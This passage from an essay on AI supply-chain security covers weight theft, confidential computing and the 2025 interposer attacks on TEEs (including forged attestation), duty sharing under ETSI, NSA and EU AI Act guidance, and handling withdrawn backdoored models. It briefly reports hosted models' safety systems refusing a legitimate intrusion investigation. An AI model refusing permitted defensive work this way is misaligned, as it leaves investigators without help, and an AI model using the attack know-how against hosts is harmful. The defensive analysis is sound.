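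A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. One trillion bytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, and Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker can't use one. RAND's measures against this are physical and organisational. At SL3, staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 bans unauthorised devices near the machines, and SL5 requires that even people with approved access can't take large amounts of data out of the room.

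Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, are harder to contain than weights. RAND extended its scheme to cover them in a later report. They are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so an employee could take a valuable one to another company without copying a file.

### How confidential computing works

The support company sends its tickets and weights to rented machines on purpose, so a limit on theft doesn't cover them. Encryption has long protected data in storage and on the network, but an ordinary computer decrypts data to work on it. Whoever administers the machine can then read the decrypted data in its memory.

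Confidential computing tries to close this gap. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that it does the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. A company could use it like this:

1. The company encrypts its weights before uploading them and keeps the key on a server of its own.
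2. The cloud provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the provider's software never has.
3. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations, starts in a confidential mode. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the system encrypts the data that passes between it and the main processor.
4. The processor computes a hash of the software in the virtual machine and signs it. The GPU produces a signed report of its own. Together, these reports are the attestation.
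5. The company's server checks the signatures and compares the hash with its list of approved software. It sends the key only if everything matches.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts work.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says this arrangement protects prompts and generated text as well as weights. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. If the administrator changes the software, its hash changes, so the company's server withholds the key.

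According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, users still have to trust AMD, its firmware and standard encryption methods. They also have to trust whoever has the physical machine not to tamper with the hardware. In most clouds, the provider both owns the hardware and runs the software that divides it among customers. Customers therefore don't have to trust the provider's software with their data, but they do have to trust the provider not to tamper with the machine.

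A TEE also does not protect a program from its own vulnerabilities. If the company's approved inference server loads messages with pickle, an attacker can exploit it inside a TEE as well as outside.

Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode doesn't encrypt traffic between GPUs, according to release notes that a user quotes in the developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*. The reply confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic but says suitable equipment may be hard to get. The benchmarking paper reports that systems with the newer Blackwell GPUs do encrypt it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) found that the design is complex and that Nvidia distributes parts of it only in compiled form, so outsiders can't easily verify such claims.

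### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used a small device called an interposer. It sits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or interfere with the data passing through.

The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, as long as the key doesn't change. An attacker watching the memory can't read a value directly but can tell when it appears at the same address again. By matching encrypted values to known ones, the attacker can gradually work out a secret.

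WireTap and TEE.fail watch the memory in this way. Battering RAM instead interferes with it, making two addresses lead to the same physical location so that the attacker can reach protected data through the wrong address. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, which current servers use.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building their equipment for under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for a similar setup in earlier work. They also needed control of the machine's operating system, which a dishonest host would already have. They extracted secrets from both Intel and AMD systems. On an Intel machine with fully trusted status, they obtained the key used to authenticate its attestations.

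A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single stolen secret, because the attacker can sign false reports for machines that have no protection. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work outside a TEE and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer. In the support company's case, the check in step 5 would succeed and the company would send its key to the attacker.

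### What the manufacturers promised

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD responded to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), stating that the attack was outside the product's published threat model and that the company planned no fix. AMD gave the same answer a month later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

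Intel's response to *TEE.fail* (2025) also kept physical attacks of this kind out of scope. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel pointed to an optional integrity protection on newer processors that helps against methods like Battering RAM, but this protection doesn't remove the repeating encrypted text that TEE.fail relies on. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. An earlier Intel design had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes of memory, while the newer one covers up to a terabyte.

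Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" secure enclaves are supposed to address. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues instead that the attacks confirm manufacturers were right to exclude physical access from their promises.

The documents support the manufacturers, since Intel had stated the limitation in 2021. But Schneier is right that many people want the technology because they don't completely trust the host. Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap in blockchain networks, where anyone could join with a machine at home if it passed attestation. These networks relied on a guarantee that the processor's manufacturer had expressly declined to give.

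A guarded data centre reduces the risk, because someone has to install the interposer by hand. But KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, suggests that maintenance staff or a government could get the necessary access and leave no trace.

The company must also make sure that its key goes to that data centre and not to a machine elsewhere with a forged report. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking the machine's location or accepting only listed processors known to be in secure places. Intel says a platform's owner can use certificates to show which machines it controls. With such a check, confidential computing still protects the support company from a curious administrator or an intruder in the provider's software. It is weaker against a state that can get into the building. RAND still recommends it at SL4, the level meant for state-sponsored attackers, but combines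 it with guards, a ban on devices and other layers, which the 2025 attacks show are needed.

### Own machines or a hosted service

With a hosted model, the provider's software normally has to read the customer's text to answer it. Running an open-weight model on the customer's own machines avoids sending that text to a provider.

When Hugging Face analysed the July 2026 intrusion, it first tried leading models behind commercial APIs. Hugging Face says the providers' safety systems blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the systems couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. It therefore switched to running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it within its own environment.

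Hugging Face describes this privacy as a second benefit, so the case is weaker evidence that companies should avoid hosted models for confidentiality alone. It also says that its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run in-house. A company should also be able to run the model on machines the intruder never reached, because otherwise the intruder might be able to read the investigation.

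The argument for using a provider is that many companies would protect their data less well themselves. RAND says organisations gain various protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and it advises those with small security budgets to rely on existing products instead of designing their own. Even at SL2, it expects qualified security staff to be available at all times. A large provider can spread that cost over thousands of customers, while the support company might have one engineer who also maintains the website. The thousands of open Ollama servers show how easily a self-hosted model can be less private than a hosted one.

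But a provider is also a more attractive target, and its customers may not know how well it protects them. The support company should consider what it would send and how it could reduce the damage from a leak. It could send questions about opening hours to a hosted model with little risk, but logs containing live passwords are much better kept on an in-house machine, provided the company can keep strangers out of it.

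The weekly fine-tuning falls between these cases. The company probably can't justify buying hardware it would use for a few hours a week, so it could rent confidential virtual machines from a large cloud provider and restrict its key to listed processors. It should still remove names and addresses from the tickets before uploading them.

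## Who is responsible for checking each crossing

Only the support company can remove names from its tickets before they leave its machines. It's less clear who should do many of the other checks. The company could examine a downloaded model itself, rely on the hub to scan it, or expect the publisher to vouch for it. If each of them assumes that another has checked the model, it will go unchecked.

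### The case for the user

Only the user, meaning whoever deploys the model, knows what it can do once it's running. The same weights are fairly harmless in a program that summarises news articles and much more dangerous in one that can issue refunds. The support company also makes the last changes, by fine-tuning the model and writing its system prompt. The publisher can't test the version that customers talk to because it never sees it.

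*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), advises treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage an attacker could do by controlling a model's output. Only the company can follow this advice, for example by restricting the order-lookup tool's permissions, which limits the damage even if nobody finds the backdoor.

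But the company can't see how the publisher trained the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may not be able to audit weights the way they can often audit open-source code. Many users also skip the checks they could do, or put too much trust in a setting such as Keras's safe mode.

### The case for the hub and the framework

If 10,000 companies download the same model and each spends a day examining it, they use more than 40 years of one person's working time, mostly repeating the same checks. A hub can scan the file once for everyone, detect suspicious patterns across accounts and remove a repository. A framework can do even better by changing a default, as PyTorch did when it restricted pickle, because this protects people who have never heard of the risk.

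This helps the support company with the model file, but the hub can't see the company's tickets, rented machines or customer ratings. The hub can't fully judge the model file either. If a model keeps recommending one brand of router, that could be a backdoor or what the router's manufacturer fine-tuned it to do. Strict defaults also block some people's models, which tempts those people to turn the defaults off.

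### The case for the producer

The producer knows which datasets went into the model, when it collected them and who labelled them. An outsider can't reconstruct all this from the weights. The producer can also fix a problem at its source, before thousands of people have copies.

If somebody reports that an attacker poisoned a website for a week in March, the support company cannot tell whether its model learned from the poisoned pages. The publisher could check if it kept records. Vassilev and colleagues say that few developers of foundation models (general models that others adapt) publish key details about their data sources. Usually, no single organisation controls all the data.

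The main weakness is that the company would be relying on the party it has reason to doubt, since a malicious publisher can write false documentation. The company also becomes a producer when it fine-tunes the model, because only the company can document which tickets it used.

### Dividing the work

I don't think any of these parties can do the whole job. A sensible rule is to give each check to whoever has the information it needs and can act on the result. For the support company, that might look like this:

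| Crossing | Producer or supplier | Hub, framework or host | Support company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files from the hub | Signs the release and documents the training data | Scans files and sets safe loading defaults | Verifies the signature and tests the version it deploys |
| Software libraries | Protects its release process | Removes malicious packages | Pins versions and hashes |
| Tickets and weights to and from rented machines | Processor maker provides attestation | Cloud provider secures the machines | Removes personal details and checks the attestation |
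| Questions and answers at the endpoint | Server's developers choose safe defaults | Cloud provider offers firewalls | Sets up logins, limits and tool permissions |
| Support tickets into the training set | None | None | Filters and records them |
| Rated conversations into the weekly training | None | None | Filters, limits and quarantines them |

The company is responsible for at least some of the checking in every row. In the last two rows, it has to do all the checking itself, because the customers who supply the data are also the people it needs protection from.

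### What official guidance assigns to whom

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, gives a detailed division. ETSI, a European standards body, sorts duties by role. A Developer creates or adapts a model, a System Operator deploys it, and a Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of its data. The support company has all three roles. Among other things, it must:

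- assess the security risks of any external component
- record its reasons for using a poorly documented or poorly secured model
- run its own evaluations of a released model that it plans to use
- repeat its data checks when it revises the model in response to user feedback
- tell customers whether it retrains on their data, and tell them before it updates the model

Advance notice is manageable for a weekly loop, but with a loop as fast as Cursor's, few customers would keep reading the notices.

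The publisher is also a Developer. It must release hashes of the model's components and document where it got public training data. ETSI recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection, because people tend to discover poisoned data after training, if at all. But ETSI also says some of the Developer's duties apply less to open-source models, so the standard may require less of the publishers whose models the company is most likely to download. The standard has no separate role for hubs.

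The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) wrote its guidance on AI data with the US agency CISA, the FBI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and others. They divide the checking between curators, who assemble datasets, and consumers, who train on them. Curators should attach a hash to each item and periodically check that it hasn't changed. Consumers should check the hashes and discard anything that doesn't match. Vassilev and colleagues recommend the same split for web data, with the provider publishing hashes and the downloader verifying them.

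The NSA also advises consumers to consider requiring a formal certificate from dataset and model providers. The certificate would cover only "known compromised data", so, like a signature, it wouldn't rule out an undiscovered backdoor. The support company is in a weak position to demand one for a model it gets free.

In March 2026, ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cyber security centre, updated its guidance on AI supply chains with the NSA, the UK's NCSC and agencies from five other countries. Under the guidance, available as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, organisations that deploy, develop or buy AI systems are responsible for most of the checks. They should keep a registry of approved model versions, require bills of materials, and make sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them.

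NCSC-NZ warns that unclear responsibilities between an organisation and its suppliers can leave security gaps, and recommends settling those responsibilities in contracts. This is good advice for dealing with a cloud provider, but much less useful with the publisher of a free model, who has usually agreed to nothing beyond a licence.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of this guidance is binding law. Vassilev and colleagues state that theirs is voluntary. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard, but adoption doesn't oblige companies to follow it. The Estonian listing, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A customer can still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

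The EU AI Act is binding, even on providers outside the EU that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act sets separate cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. The duty for high-risk systems, in Article 15, covers attacks such as data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components.

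In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives the date for general-purpose models.

| Cybersecurity duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
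| Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education (Article 15) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products (Article 15) | 2 August 2028 |

Therefore, only the duty for general-purpose models applies in December 2026. Some other parts of the Act took effect on 2 December, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They include new prohibitions and a transparency duty for older systems that generate text, images or sound, but no duty to check a model or dataset for tampering.

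The Act's cybersecurity duties may not apply to anyone in the running example. A chatbot that answers product questions probably isn't high-risk, and a small open-weight model is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. That would change if the company adapted its system to screen job applicants, although Article 15 still wouldn't apply until December 2027. Data protection law is separate and can apply to the customers' details in the tickets.

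### Early decisions and late evidence

Batzolis and colleagues examined how these duties are spread over the lifecycle. They took provisions from the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They assigned each to a part of the lifecycle and asked whether it mainly shapes a decision, such as which data to use, or produces evidence, such as a log or report.

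Ten of the 11 provisions for the data and model stages shape decisions, while all 22 for later stages, from release handover to daily operation, produce evidence. Most of the evidence that regulators can examine therefore comes after the most consequential choices have been made. The support company could keep perfect logs and report every incident without any outsider having examined its choice of base model or training tickets.

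Batzolis and colleagues also identified three points where responsibility changes hands. When the data team passes its records to the model team, no outside body checks that they're complete. When the provider releases the model, it passes on the technical documentation. When another organisation deploys the model, it becomes responsible for logging and human oversight, but it usually can't see the decisions made during development. Batzolis and colleagues consider the release the most consequential, because gaps in the documentation are hard to fix afterwards.

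These findings come from analysing documents, so they don't show that companies with more early evidence have fewer compromises. Batzolis and colleagues call their mapping interpretive and accept that other analysts might place some provisions differently. Counting provisions also gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a major one.

Their claim that enforcement is "absent" at the early stages seems too strong. They themselves place Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers data governance for high-risk systems, in the data layer, and a provider that breaks it can be fined. But Article 10 is one of the postponed duties, so the claim is more accurate now than it will be in 2028.

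### Telling people about a withdrawn model

Suppose the publisher discovers a backdoor in its model and deletes the repository six months after the support company downloaded the model. Nobody can download it from there any more, but the company's copy works as before. If the company's servers load the weights from local storage, they won't show an error.

The publisher knows about the problem but may not know who has the model. The hub may be able to contact people who downloaded the model while logged in, but it might have only a network address for anonymous downloads. The support company knows which model it uses but doesn't know that anything is wrong with it.

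ETSI requires Developers to notify System Operators of security updates. This works for a supplier with a list of customers, but the publisher of a free model often doesn't have one. ETSI doesn't require Developers to recall old copies. It also doesn't require hubs to contact past downloaders, because the standard gives them no role.

A public list of withdrawn files would avoid the need to know who has a copy. The publisher or hub would post the files' hashes, and companies' software would check the models in use against the list every day. The publisher or hub should sign each entry, because anyone who could add a false one could shut down other people's models.

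The list wouldn't catch fine-tuned or quantised versions of the bad model, because their hashes are different. Whoever makes the new version has to record the original's hash, and the company has to check both that hash and the new version's. The NSA similarly advises organisations to track the training data of each model's ancestors. A hub could warn users of public models that declare a withdrawn model as their base, but it can't see the support company's private model.

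Withdrawn datasets cause the same problem one step earlier. ETSI recommends recording the source and collection time of data, which would help a developer find out whether its copy was affected. If the developer copied a web page on 1 March and an attacker changed the page on 3 March, the developer has the clean version. Without the dates, the developer might have to treat the whole dataset as suspect.

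### Who has to retrain

The repair depends on why the publisher withdrew the model. If the repository contained a malicious pickle file, the company has to clean its machines and replace its credentials, but the weights may be fine. If the weights contain a backdoor, the repair probably needs more training, which neither party can do alone because the publisher has the original data and computing power and the company has the tickets. The publisher would have to release a clean base model for the company to fine-tune and test again.

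ETSI doesn't require the publisher or the support company to retrain the model. Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and have a contingency plan for when they can't. The support company is also a Developer, so it needs its own plan in case the publisher does nothing.

ETSI recommends that a System Operator be able to restore a "known good state", but the company can't do that with its usual plan of rolling back to an earlier version, because every version of its model comes from the same bad base. The company needs a second base model that it has already tested, or enough staff to answer customers while the chatbot is off. If it has to keep the chatbot running in the meantime, it should at least disconnect the order database.

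The company will probably have to pay for this itself, because common open-weight licences, such as Apache 2.0, offer no warranty. A paid supplier might agree to give prompt notice, supply a clean replacement and contribute to the cost of fine-tuning it, which is a reason to negotiate these terms in advance.

Retraining will go much faster if the company has kept its cleaned tickets, training settings and fixed test set. If it has promised customers to delete their tickets after a certain time, the new model will have less to learn from. ETSI also tells companies to delete the applicable data securely when they retire a model. The support company should still keep the old model's hash and the dates it was in use, so it can work out which customers received answers from that model.
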